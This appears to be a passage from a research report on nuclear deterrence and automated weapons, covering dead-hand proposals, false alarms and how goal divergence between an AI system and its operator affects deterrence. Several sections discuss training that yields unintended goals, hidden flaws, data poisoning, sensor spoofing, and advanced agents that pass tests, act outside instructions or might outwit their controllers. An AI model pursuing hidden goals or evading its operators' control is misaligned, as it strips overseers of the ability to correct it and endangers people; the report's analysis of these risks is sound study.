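In the example, with qv at 0.90, qc would have to reach 0.70 before the target stopped caring whether it complied. The owner would have reason to regret buying the machine at a much lower qc. Suppose that under human control the rival crosses the line in one crisis in twenty, because its leaders misjudge the threat or want the prize unusually badly. The chance of a nuclear strike in any one crisis is then 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 2.5%. With the automatic system, the chance is 2% even if the rival never crosses, and a crossing makes a strike almost certain. Automation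 therefore reduces the overall chance only if it cuts crossings from one crisis in twenty to about one in 200. If the rival would have crossed in only one crisis in a hundred under human control, the chance of a strike would have been about 1.3%, so the machine makes nuclear war more likely even if it deters every crossing.

The condition also leaves out a third option, attacking the machine or its owner before the system is ready. Kahn thought many people would find building a doomsday machine the most provocative thing an opponent could do short of an attack, and some would find it more provocative than an attack.

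### What automatic firing adds to a defence

This reasoning comes from work on deterrence by punishment, but part of it also applies to deterrence by denial. A defence that fires automatically removes doubt about whether the defender will fire, but not about whether the shots will work.

In the earlier example of a prize worth 100 and an attack costing 30, the attacker was deterred only if it believed that the defence would hold more than seven times in ten. Suppose a small country has interceptors that would hold eight times in ten if used. They belong to a distant ally, and the attacker thinks there is a three in four chance that the ally will use them. The attacker's estimate of d, the chance that the defence holds, is then 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60, so the attack goes ahead. If the interceptors fire automatically, d rises to 0.80 and the attacker no longer expects to gain from attacking.

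A country defending its own territory gains less from giving up human choice. Attackers already expect it to shoot down incoming missiles, because doing so is not suicidal. The case for giving up human choice in deterrence by denial therefore rests mostly on reaction time, and on alliances where the attacker doubts that an ally will join the defence.

### The case for an American dead hand

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, by the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019), is the best-known recent proposal for automating nuclear retaliation. Its title comes from the Western nickname for the Soviet Perimeter system. Their main argument is that newer weapons could leave a president even less time to respond than ballistic missiles do. A hypersonic cruise missile might hit six minutes after launch, and stealthy cruise missiles can fly low on winding routes that avoid radar. The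 first weapons to land might destroy the command network. If a president cannot detect an attack, choose a response and send the order before that happens, a rival may believe that a surprise attack could succeed.

Lowther and McGiffin consider three other remedies before artificial intelligence. First, the United States could build forces able to absorb a surprise attack and then retaliate, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. This would mean accepting many American deaths in the initial attack and radically changing a modernisation plan that already costs $494 billion over ten years. Second, the United States could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, a policy they call antithetical to American values. Third, it could place missiles near its rivals' borders, so that they too would have only minutes to respond, in the hope of driving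 everyone to negotiate. This would fail if one nuclear power refused to take part.

Their fourth option is a system to which the president gives instructions in advance. It would detect an attack, choose the fitting response from those approved, and direct the forces to carry it out. This is a form of predelegation, which means granting authority in advance to use weapons under stated conditions, and here a machine receives that authority. They concede that artificial intelligence fails often, that a program cannot learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly as it can learn the board game Go, and that experts' fears of losing control of such systems deserve attention. They also write that they mainly want people to take the shrinking time for decisions seriously, whichever remedy the country chooses.

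Five years later they described the procedure in more detail in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. A new president would go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and show the president the response closest to the one chosen earlier. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic mode and tell the adversary. From then on it would match any attack to a response and authorise the launch by itself.

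The planning exercise has merit even for someone who dislikes the rest of the proposal. According to the follow-up, a president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the warning, review the options and decide, without ever having practised. Rehearsing in peacetime would help, and it doesn't require an automatic mode.

### Accidents, hacking and the limits of speed

The first reactions were hostile. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described the plan as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the United States should not reopen the question of building a dead hand. Lowther and McGiffin can fairly answer that the president chooses the responses in their design. But in automatic mode the system still determines whether an attack is under way, and that step is the most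 likely to go wrong.

Schwartz and Horowitz give two examples of automated systems failing in civilian life. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, and automated trading contributed to the 2010 "flash crash", which wiped out hundreds of billions of dollars of market value within minutes. People eventually corrected both faults, but after a mistaken nuclear launch there might be nobody left who could correct the error.

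To address such fears, the follow-up proposes that several algorithms of different design must agree before a warning goes forward, with a human stepping in if they disagree. Using different designs reduces the risk that all the algorithms fail for the same reason, unless they share training data or a satellite. But the rule can also slow the response. If three independent algorithms each recognise 95% of real attacks, all three will recognise only about 86% of them. In the remaining one in seven, the decision goes back to a human who has lost some of the few minutes the system was meant to save.

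More basically, faster software cannot act on an attack that the sensors have missed. The existing American system confirms a launch by checking infrared satellites against long-range radar, and the follow-up praises this as a safeguard. But Lowther and McGiffin worry most about weapons that are hard to detect or track. If the first sign of a stealthy cruise missile is an explosion, an automatic system has had no chance to respond during the missile's flight. It could still order retaliation if the president is dead, but submarines at sea with instructions for that case could also retaliate, with people deciding whether the conditions have been met.

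Hacking adds a danger that accident statistics would not capture. A third country or a terrorist group might feed the system false data to start a war between two of its enemies, or an adversary might disable the system just before attacking. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, accepts that an automatic trigger is appealing because it does not depend on human resolve and leaves less ambiguity about the response. But he objects that spoofed sensors, poisoned training data and attacks staged to look like someone else's could set it off or stop it from working, with nobody able to intervene. These dangers arise even when the machine works as programmed, and a system with aims of its own would add others.

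### Secret machines and public ones

Automatic retaliation, like a defence, deters only an attacker who knows about it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), on which Schelling advised, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but has not yet announced it when a rogue American general sends his bombers, so the machine does not deter him. A secret system may still give its owner's leaders less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, since they can be sure that retaliation will follow even if they are killed.

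A government can easily announce the system but would struggle to prove that it is switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a government is very unlikely to share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. And if automation brings an advantage in bargaining, a government can try to gain it without the risk by lying about having switched the system on. Intelligence reports could help the other side judge the claim, and so could the circumstances, because a leader who is losing a war or distrusts his own generals might really accept the risk.

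The claim can have some effect even if the target is not certain it is true. In the numerical example, a target that sees a one-in-ten chance that the machine is on faces an expected penalty of about 35, compared with 29 under human control. A target that stands to gain 50 will hold back only if it thinks the machine is at least 36% likely to be on. Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on British members of parliament and the public, and found modest effects.

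An off switch would make the American system safer, but it would also weaken the commitment. Schelling's box works because its owner cannot stop it, whereas a rival may expect the president to return the American system to manual mode once war is close. The commitment would still have some value because the default changes. Under human control, no missiles launch if the president freezes or dies, but in automatic mode they launch unless somebody intervenes in time.

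Once a system is public, an enemy can probe it. If the enemy knows that five explosions trigger retaliation, it can plan an attack with four. It can also jam a radar, or send aircraft towards the border to see which sensors respond. Schelling suggests in a footnote that a more automatic mechanism gives an enemy less incentive to test its owner's nerve. That is true, but the enemy may want to test the software instead. The owner can make probing harder by keeping the trigger vague, but then the enemy cannot be sure which actions are safe, so its estimate of qc rises and the system deters less.

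An attacker risks much less by probing an automatic air defence than by probing automatic retaliation. It can send a few drones, lose them, and learn how quickly the defence reacts and which radars it uses. Keeping the software secret is therefore valuable for deterrence by denial too, but the defender can still show that its interceptors hit targets without revealing the code.

### Why leaders keep the choice

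Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), question whether anyone has to give up control for a nuclear threat to work. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had chosen these events, but each could still choose how to respond. Pauly and McDermott argue that unless a doomsday machine already exists, somebody has to make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

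In their account, the uncertainty comes largely from that person. Leaders get angry or frightened, want revenge, and misread what an opponent intended. A rival that knows this cannot count on restraint, even where retaliation would be irrational. This would explain why qv under human control is 0.30 rather than zero in the example. It also weakens the case for automation, because human unpredictability already supplies some of the credibility that the machine is supposed to create. But a frightened leader may also retaliate against an attack that never happened, so emotion raises qc as well.

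Reiter goes further and argues that states hardly tie their hands at all. Leaders fear being dragged into what he calls the wrong war, one they would not choose to fight when the time came, so they accept a less credible threat in order to keep a way out. James Fearon, a leading theorist of crisis bargaining, had argued the reverse, that leaders should generally tie their hands when they can, despite the greater risk of war. Reiter finds that the alliance treaties signed since 1945 all contain language that lets a member stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. His *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (2025), a later chapter of the same book, concludes that no state has let a computer carry out a commitment to go to war, and that Perimeter is no exception.

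The record since 1945 favours Reiter on automation, but it is short. Only a few countries have had nuclear weapons, and for most of that time computers were a poor substitute for an officer's judgement. Reiter allows that leaders may tie their hands in narrow circumstances. A government that expects to lose its leadership in a surprise attack might be such a case. He also makes the wider claim that crises almost never escalate by accident, but Weiner argues in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence* that the nuclear powers have avoided disaster partly through luck. If she is right, the absence of accidental wars is weaker evidence of leaders' control over events than Reiter supposes.

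Reiter expects leaders who want to be believed to sink costs instead, which means paying for something expensive before any challenge comes. Missile defences fit this description because their owner has paid for them before a crisis begins. Owning them commits it only to firing at incoming weapons. They can also make it easier for an opponent to show restraint. Reiter's *Untied Hands* (2025), a short essay on the book, cites Iran's 2025 attack on an American base that Iran knew was guarded by missile defences. He reads the choice of target as deliberate restraint, since Iran retaliated without making more dangerous attacks on American warships, and the fighting did not spread.

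## Theory: deterrence when the system's goals differ from its operator's

A machine that retaliates without human approval cannot hold back out of fear, but it deters as its operator wants only if it acts on the operator's aims. Goal divergence is a gap between what a system acts to achieve and what its operator wants. Governments faced a similar problem with people decades ago, when they had to decide how far to trust their own officers with nuclear weapons.

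### Trusting the commander

Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and must never go off otherwise, but measures that help with one requirement often hurt the other. The American political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never problem. A lock that needs a code from the president stops a rogue officer but also makes the weapon useless if the president is dead. As an article in War on the Rocks points out, a government that favours "always" may have to accept a greater risk that a weapon will go off without a legitimate order.

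Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add civilian control as a further requirement and argue that predelegation favours "always" over both "never" and civilian control. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven American commanders had authority to launch nuclear weapons under certain conditions. The main benefit was that an attack on Washington could not prevent retaliation. Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions himself and wanted every commander to understand their spirit as well as their letter. But in 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who ran the bomber force, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off, which would have been a first strike based on his own reading of the evidence.

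Locks could not stop a commander from misusing the authority to launch, because that authority existed for when nobody could reach the president, so the commander needed everything required to issue a valid order. Feaver and Geers conclude that such a commander must be able to make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone further down the chain. The safety of the arrangement therefore depends on the commander's integrity. A machine with the same authority would create the same difficulty, since the crews receiving its order could not check whether the president would have wanted it.

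Feaver and Geers think the case for predelegation is much stronger for defensive weapons, such as the nuclear-armed air defence missiles of the 1950s. These missiles were useful only for a very short time, and a mistaken shot would have exploded mainly in American and Canadian airspace, with less risk of escalation than a bomb on enemy territory. The same reasoning favours automating interception before automating retaliation. Predelegation was still politically difficult, because the explosions also threatened allies, and Eisenhower accepted the policy reluctantly.

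The timing of delegation also matters. Some states may change their nuclear command arrangements as a crisis develops, according to a study of smaller nuclear powers published by the Institute for Security and Technology (2020). The political scientist Giles David Arceneaux argues that delegating nuclear authority to lower-level commanders early in a crisis endangers strategic stability. The rival then faces a growing chance of a strike it did nothing to provoke while it is deciding whether to wait.

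### When an agent with different aims helps

In economics, the principal is the person who delegates a task and the agent is the one who carries it out. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI support for managers, summarises the usual view that delegation saves the principal's attention but becomes risky when the agent has different objectives and is hard to monitor. On this view, the principal should want an agent whose aims are as close as possible to its own.

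There is an important exception. John Vickers in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, showed that a principal facing a rival can gain by appointing an agent who wants something else. In Fershtman and Judd's model, two firms' owners care only about profit, but each can tell its manager to maximise

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales

Suppose the market price is 100 minus the total number of units sold, and each unit costs 40 to make. If α is 1, the manager simply maximises profit. If α is 0.625, the manager behaves as if a unit cost only 25, and makes more of them. The other firm's manager, seeing this coming, cuts production to keep the price from collapsing. Putting these numbers into the model gives:

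| What the managers maximise | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 400 | 400 |
| A's manager also values sales, B's does not | 450 | 225 |
| Both also value sales, each with the best α given the other's | 288 | 288 |

Firm A's owner earns more by hiring someone who does not try to maximise the owner's profit. But firm B's owner can do the same, and then both are worse off than if neither had done so. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) likewise finds that all the competing firms would prefer that none of them delegated.

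This strategy depends on the rival knowing the manager's incentives. If a bonus for sales is secret, the manager overproduces but the rival has no reason to cut back. The strategy also depends on how the rival responds. When firms compete on price, each owner wants a manager who is less keen on sales, because a high price encourages the other firm to raise its own.

Fershtman and Judd wrote about firms, so applying their result to weapons is an inference. If the rival's best response to a more aggressive system is to back off, a government gains from a system more willing to fight than the government itself is, but it would do better with a milder one if the rival's best response is to arm or strike first. Krainin and Slinkman (2017) reach a closer result about war in *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*. They model two countries bargaining under the threat of war, and find that a country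 able to select its leader will always choose one biased towards war. They do not consider machines, but a government that could set a machine's bias would have a similar incentive.

Delegation can also help when the agent has the same aims as the principal. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews behavioural experiments in which people hand their moves in a game to an autonomous agent. Delegating works as a commitment because they cannot change course mid-game in an emotional reaction to other players' moves. This benefit comes from fixing the decision in advance, so it disappears if the agent does something else.

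### Where divergence comes from

A rule can require actions that its author did not intend. In 1968 the American plan for the president's death or disappearance provided, in certain circumstances, for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. President Johnson's advisers recommended changing it so that the response could be directed at either country alone and a conventional attack would bring only a non-nuclear reply. Officers following the original plan could have attacked a country that had done nothing. An automated system applies its rules just as literally. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, imagines a naval blockade of armed drones with orders to engage any foreign platform that comes within a set distance. Those orders would apply to a ferry that had lost its engine and drifted within that distance.

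Machine learning creates a different problem, because training can produce a goal that nobody wrote down. Suppose engineers train an air defence system in simulations and score it on the share of incoming missiles it destroys. The operator also wants it to spare airliners and save interceptors for a second wave. If the simulations contain few airliners and end after the first wave, firing at everything earns the best score, so training will encourage it. The engineers may see only excellent results until the system operates where many airliners fly. Researchers disagree about how far a learned goal might depart from the intended one. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, leaves open whether to expect small or extreme departures.

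The supplier may also have its own aims. A company can prohibit some military uses in its contract or train a model to refuse them. Either can conflict with what a government wants, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but a refusal built into the model may appear only in the middle of an operation. Suppliers can also change their terms. *Computer says, "war"?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) recounts how OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024 while keeping a ban on weapons development, and how Google removed its commitment not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. The classic theories of delegation assume that an organisation can revise the limits on its own agents, which it cannot do if the supplier controls those limits. An officer who approves every action may also have less power than it seems, because a system that chooses which options to show can acquire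 what *Behavioural feasible set* calls real authority, leaving the officer with only formal authority.

Finally, the adversary can create the divergence by poisoning the training data, feeding the sensors false signals or hacking the code. This differs from an ordinary mistake because the adversary can choose when it happens. An article published by the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that a country flooding a very advanced AI system with corrupted data, hoping only to confuse it, might damage the part that keeps it within its operator's wishes. This would remove the restraints on a weapon aimed at the attacker. The article adds that nuclear powers might therefore agree not to interfere with such systems. This argument concerns future superintelligent systems, so it is much more speculative than the danger of a spoofed radar.

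### What divergence does to a defence

In the earlier example, with a prize worth 100 and an attack costing 30, the attacker holds back if it thinks the defence has more than a 0.70 chance of holding. Suppose it believes that chance to be 0.80 as long as the system acts as intended. Let a be the probability that it does. If the defence fails completely whenever the system acts on some other goal, it deters when

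a × d > 1 − C/V

If a is 0.85, the left side is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and the attack goes ahead. Denial works when the attacker expects the system to act as intended, and succeed, often enough to make the attack unprofitable.

The threshold comes from ordinary deterrence reasoning, but multiplying d by a is an inference about how divergence between the system's goals and its operator's would enter the calculation. Because a has the same mathematical role as P(track) in Wilkening's formula, buying more interceptors cannot make up for a low a.

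Assuming complete failure is quite pessimistic. If the system would still stop four attacks in ten while pursuing the wrong goal, the overall share stopped is 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.74, and the defence deters after all. A system that had learned to fire too often might even stop more missiles, but it would endanger any airliners nearby.

With d at 0.80, a has to be above 0.875 for the defender to be on the right side of the line. To be 95% confident of that from tests alone, the defender would need about 23 tests in a row without any divergence. Engineers can run that many simulations in an afternoon, but the results are weak evidence if the simulation omits whatever would set off the unintended behaviour in war. Live tests are more realistic but much scarcer. The American GMD system has had 20 intercept tests since 1999.

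Deterrence depends on the attacker's estimate of a, which could be too high or too low. An attacker that has never considered divergence will value the defence at 0.80 and be deterred. One that has read about another country's system misbehaving may doubt a reliable defence.

### What divergence does to a threat

To deter a rival, automatic retaliation has to satisfy the threat-and-assurance condition, (qv − qc)L > G, which means that crossing the line must add more to the rival's expected losses than the rival gains by crossing. If the loss L is 100, the gain G is 20, and a system strikes with probability qv = 0.50 after a violation and qc = 0.35 without one, crossing adds only (0.50 − 0.35) × 100 = 15 to the rival's expected losses, so the threat fails. The rival expects to lose 35 by complying and only 30, after counting its gain, by crossing. The human leader in the earlier example was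 less likely to strike in both situations, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.01, but deterred the rival because crossing added 29 to its expected losses.

A little algebra shows why. Take the reliable automatic system from the same example, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.02. Now suppose that in a fraction m of crises it acts on some other goal and strikes with probability s, whatever the rival has done. Then

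qv = (1 − m) × 0.90 + ms

qc = (1 − m) × 0.02 + ms

Subtracting one from the other removes ms and leaves (1 − m) × 0.88. Violence unrelated to the rival's behaviour therefore adds nothing to deterrence.

This formula also shows that the failed threat is an extreme case. To move from 0.90 and 0.02 to 0.50 and 0.35, m has to be about 0.83, which means that the system ignores its instructions in five crises out of six. Deterrence survives until m reaches about 0.77, whereas in the denial example a divergence of only 12.5% ended it. Much of this contrast comes from the examples' starting values, because the defence started only slightly above its threshold and the threat started far above its own.

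But a threat can still deter long after it has become too dangerous to keep. If m is 0.10 and s is 0.50, the rival still has strong reason not to cross the line, but even if it complies, it has a nearly 7% chance of suffering a nuclear strike in each crisis. An operator who judged the system only by whether the rival crossed would think it was working well. The calculation with m is an inference from Schelling's idea that a threat must spare those who comply.

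### Known bias and hidden goals

A known bias can strengthen a threat if it applies only after a violation. Suppose everyone knows that a system will retaliate in some cases where its leader would hesitate, so that qv is 0.60 and qc stays at 0.02. The expected penalty for crossing is then 58, enough to deter a rival that stands to gain 50. The human leader could not deter that rival. This is the military counterpart of Fershtman and Judd's aggressive manager. The bias strengthens the threat only if the rival understands it and the system distinguishes between crossing the line and approaching it.

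A hidden goal, by contrast, can give the rival a reason to sabotage the system even when the threat still deters it from crossing the line. Suppose the rival sees a one-in-five chance that the system has a flaw that makes it strike half the time whether or not the rival crosses, and otherwise expects it to be reliable. The chance of being hit after complying is then 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.116, which raises the rival's expected loss from holding back from 2 to 11.6. Crossing would still be far worse, with an expected loss of about 62 after subtracting the gain. But if the rival could disable the system at an expected total loss of 10, sabotage would be its best option.

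The operator might not know about the flaw either. Sacks classifies autonomous weapons by whether they behave predictably and whether their owner has convinced the other side that they do. If both are true, the weapons act as a tripwire, which he considers the most stable arrangement. If the other side wrongly believes the weapons are predictable, the owner is bluffing, and deterrence lasts until somebody finds out. If the system has an undiscovered goal, its owner is in this position without knowing it. The owner's leaders would sincerely but mistakenly promise that the system fires only at ships that cross the line.

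Sacks accepts that unpredictability might itself frighten an attacker. But under the threat-and-assurance condition, an unpredictable system makes staying put more dangerous as well as advancing. He recommends open testing instead, so that rivals can see how the weapons behave, although what they learn could help them plan an attack.

### Proving what a system will do

Clifton notes that AI systems lack signals of intent that evolved in humans, such as visible anger, and that the credibility of an AI system's commitments probably depends on how well others can interpret the system. A rival's intelligence service can study a general's career and temperament, but it may learn little from a neural network even if it steals a copy.

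Computer programs could, in principle, do better than people. Clifton describes a result by the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. If both submit the same program, and it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, the programs cooperate even in a single round, and neither player can gain by switching to another program.

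Clifton also explains why reading the code may not be enough. Suppose two robots play the game by pressing buttons. Each can verify that the other's program has chosen to cooperate, but not that the other's arm will press the corresponding button. Clifton calls this a credibility gap. An arms inspector who checked a copy of the software would face the same problem, because nobody could be sure that copy was the one connected to the missiles.

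Better proof could also make matters worse. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so each wants to do it first, and they crash if both do it at once. Clifton calls this a commitment race. Drivers who can watch each other closely are less likely to do it simultaneously, but being watched also makes throwing out the wheel worthwhile. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that technology built to bind AI agents to cooperative promises could also bind them to threats. When a threat is made through an AI agent, no human decides whether to carry it out, and the report illustrates how this could end in disaster with a false alarm aboard a nuclear submarine.

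### Orders, malfunctions and excuses

Governments in a crisis communicate partly through what their forces do. A warning shot means "stop" and a pause in firing may mean "let's talk", provided that the other side believes somebody ordered it. Suppose that, during one week of a crisis, there is a 10% chance that leaders order a warning shot and a 1% chance that their drones fire one without an order. A rival that comes under fire can then be about 91% sure that the shot was ordered. If the two chances were equal, it could be only 50% sure.

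Restraint stops working as a signal in the same way. A government may hold fire to show that it wants to end the fighting, but its rival may conclude that the system has broken down. Sacks emphasises that a signal succeeds only if the receiver interprets it as the sender intended. He is writing about unpredictable weapons in general, and one reason a weapon might be unpredictable is that its goals differ from its operator's.

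Dishonest governments could exploit this confusion. Erskine and Miller worry that people will wrongly attribute agency to machines, which would let leaders escape moral responsibility for decisions about war. Their subject is blame, but the concern also applies to bargaining. A government could order its drones to sink a patrol boat, see how the other side reacts, and then blame a software fault.

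A state hit by a strike that the attacker blames on a malfunction has no good general policy. Accepting every such claim invites more attacks. Treating every strike as deliberate gives governments a strong reason to keep their systems under control, but a real malfunction may then lead to war. An honest government can make its explanation more believable by doing something a liar would be reluctant to do, such as switching off every system of that type until the crisis is over, though this is hard if those systems also protect its cities.

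The difficulty is less severe for a defence that only intercepts missiles, because its owner does not have to explain why it shot one down. But the same battery might hit a surveillance aircraft outside its owner's airspace, and the owner would then have to persuade a suspicious neighbour that it had not intended the strike.

### Whether anyone can deter the machine

So far, this report has considered how to deter a rival from attacking. If an automated system decides for itself whether to use force, someone may need to deter it too.

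Threatening punishment deters only if it endangers something the target values. A president might hold back to save the country's ports. A system trained only to destroy enemy radars has no reason to take the ports into account, so threatening them would deter its owner but not the system. If the owner cannot intervene in time, deterring the owner does not help. Clifton distinguishes threats against an AI delegate's objectives from threats against what its human overseer ultimately values, and thinks threats against the overseer's values might be much worse. But a rival trying to deter a weapon already in action must threaten the delegate's objectives, which the rival may not know.

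Denial looks more promising, because even a system with strange goals has no reason to attempt something it expects to fail. However, the attempt must also involve a loss that matters to the system. If it places no value on the drones it loses, C in the attacker's inequality is zero, and only a perfect defence will deter it. Military planners like uncrewed weapons partly because losing them is cheap, so this problem may be common even when the system's goals match its operator's. A designer could reduce it by making the system weigh its losses, or harm to its own country, roughly as a human commander would.

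The system would also have to notice the threat and interpret it correctly. Sacks cites wargames in which autonomous systems were worse than people at understanding signals, so it is unclear whether a threat that would stop a government would affect its software. The argument about C follows from the attacker's inequality, but Clifton treats how AI agents behave under threat as a question for research.

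### Does fire-control software have goals?

A sceptic could object that all of this describes a machine with a mind, whereas the software in an air defence battery is closer to a thermostat. It calculates trajectories and applies rules, but has no plans or desires. Erskine and Miller take a similar view of much more sophisticated technology, arguing that existing language models imitate deliberation without being capable of it, and that the real danger is people ceding decisions to them.

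The objection is largely right about narrow software. Such a program has no reason to conceal a flaw during testing or resist being switched off, so there is nothing to deter. When engineers find a bad rule, they can correct it and expect the correction to last.

But neither worked case requires the system to have desires. The defence calculation uses only the probability that the system does what its operator intended, and the threat calculation uses only the probabilities of a strike with and without a violation. A badly written rule or a spoofed sensor can change those probabilities even in a system as simple as a thermostat. For such software, "goal divergence" is an awkward name for a familiar engineering problem, but the effect on deterrence is the same, and the rival still has difficulty telling an order from a malfunction.

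The objection weakens as the software takes on more of the decision. In December 2024 OpenAI and the defence company Anduril announced a partnership to improve air defences and help operators make faster decisions. The American company Scale AI has adapted a Meta language model for planning military operations. Erskine and Miller describe both as steps towards AI that informs decisions about going to war. These models may only imitate, but a model that imitates a reckless adviser can still give reckless advice. AI agents that plan and act over many steps are harder still to compare to a thermostat, and some have already acted outside their instructions. The Modern War Institute article draws a basic distinction between the Cold War doomsday machine, a simple object that might go off by accident, and an advanced AI system that might outwit the people controlling it. An engineer can fix a fire-control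 program by correcting its rules, but retraining an agent may teach it to pass the test without changing what it does in a war.

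## False alarms, launch on warning and the Soviet Perimeter system

The machines that have falsely reported nuclear attacks so far had no goals of their own. One radar system identified the moon as a wave of missiles, a test program appeared on live warning screens, and a faulty chip put twos in place of zeros in the count of incoming missiles. Such faults can start a war only if somebody acts on the false warning before finding the mistake, and several governments have made plans to launch their missiles before the first incoming warhead lands.

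### Why governments plan to launch on warning

Early warning began as part of air defence. In the 1950s the United States built radars across the Arctic, mainly so that its fighters and anti-aircraft missiles would be ready for Soviet bombers. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, trace how this purpose faded in the 1960s, when missiles became the main threat and nobody had a working defence against them. Warning shifted from supporting deterrence by denial to mostly supporting deterrence by punishment, by giving American bombers time to take off and leaders time to choose a response.

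Bombers can take off on a doubtful warning because their crews can turn back, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile. A government with missiles in silos therefore has to decide whether to fire them or risk losing them. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) describes American fears in the 1970s that thousands of Soviet missiles could destroy both the land-based Minuteman missiles and the command posts that controlled them. In 1979 the United States adopted a posture called "launch under attack". The launch order would still rest on sensor evidence, although the name sounds more cautious than "launch on warning". An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and the launch sequence takes at least five, which leaves at most about 25 minutes to detect the attack, assess it, reach the president and decide.

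Submarines make the problem worse. Wainstein and colleagues estimated that the coastal radars of the time would give three to seven minutes of warning, depending on the submarine's position. The Soviet Union had at least as much reason to worry as the United States, because it kept most of its warheads on land-based missiles.

Launch on warning can help deter a first strike, because an attack on silos gains little if they are already empty. But Falcone and colleagues doubt that the United States still needs the option. They cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survive a first strike. Many Russian silos would also be empty by then, so the surviving missiles would have fewer targets to hit. Even if no president would ever use the option, an attacker still has to allow for it, which is an argument for keeping it.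 But keeping it also means that the president must decide whether to launch whenever a convincing alarm comes in.

### From sensor to president

Two senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), give the best public description of the American warning sequence in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Infrared satellites detect a launch first and compare its heat with the signatures of known Soviet missiles, and ground radars detect the missiles minutes later. Because the two methods detect different physical effects, something that causes a false alarm in one should not cause a false alarm in the other.

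The data go to four command posts. The most important is the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado. The others are Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, the Pentagon's command centre, and an alternate centre in Maryland. If something looks wrong, the officers on duty hold a conference call, and there are three levels:

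| Conference | Who takes part | Number held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 routine, plus 147 on possible threats to North America |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | None |

The first level is so busy because satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch also pick up natural events that look similar. At the second level, commanders can start protecting their forces, for instance by getting aircraft ready to take off, but the president isn't involved until the third.

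Two of the four threat assessments were the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, which are discussed with the main cases below. The other two had ordinary causes. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles for training. Odom (1980) noted in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the projected path of one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

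Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the October call. Odom (1979) reported in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that one of three West Coast radars had detected a submarine launch with high confidence and predicted an impact 150 nautical miles off the coast. The duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told Brzezinski that the call had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he had left.

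### Thule, October 1960

The American missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland began operating on 30 September 1960. Five days later it reported a threat from objects coming over the horizon. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) says the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty.

The radar had detected the moon. An echo from the moon takes more than two and a half seconds to return. By then, a radar built to watch for missiles has sent out more pulses, so its computer can match the echo to the wrong pulse and calculate that the object is close. Engineers later improved the filtering to remove such echoes.

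Wainstein and colleagues report that the system predicted no impact points and that both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting at the time, which made a Soviet attack seem unlikely.

Accounts differ widely on how long it took to identify the Thule false alarm and how far the response went. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Alice in Wonderland*, which reproduces a passage from a 1973 book, reports that aircraft took off, crews fuelled missiles and twenty minutes passed before anyone realised the alarm was false. The official history contains none of this, and the book calls the radar White Alice, which was the name of a communications network in Alaska. The 99.9% figure is also hard to reconcile with a system that could not predict where the missiles would land. Thule was probably the least dangerous of the five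 cases.

### NORAD, November 1979

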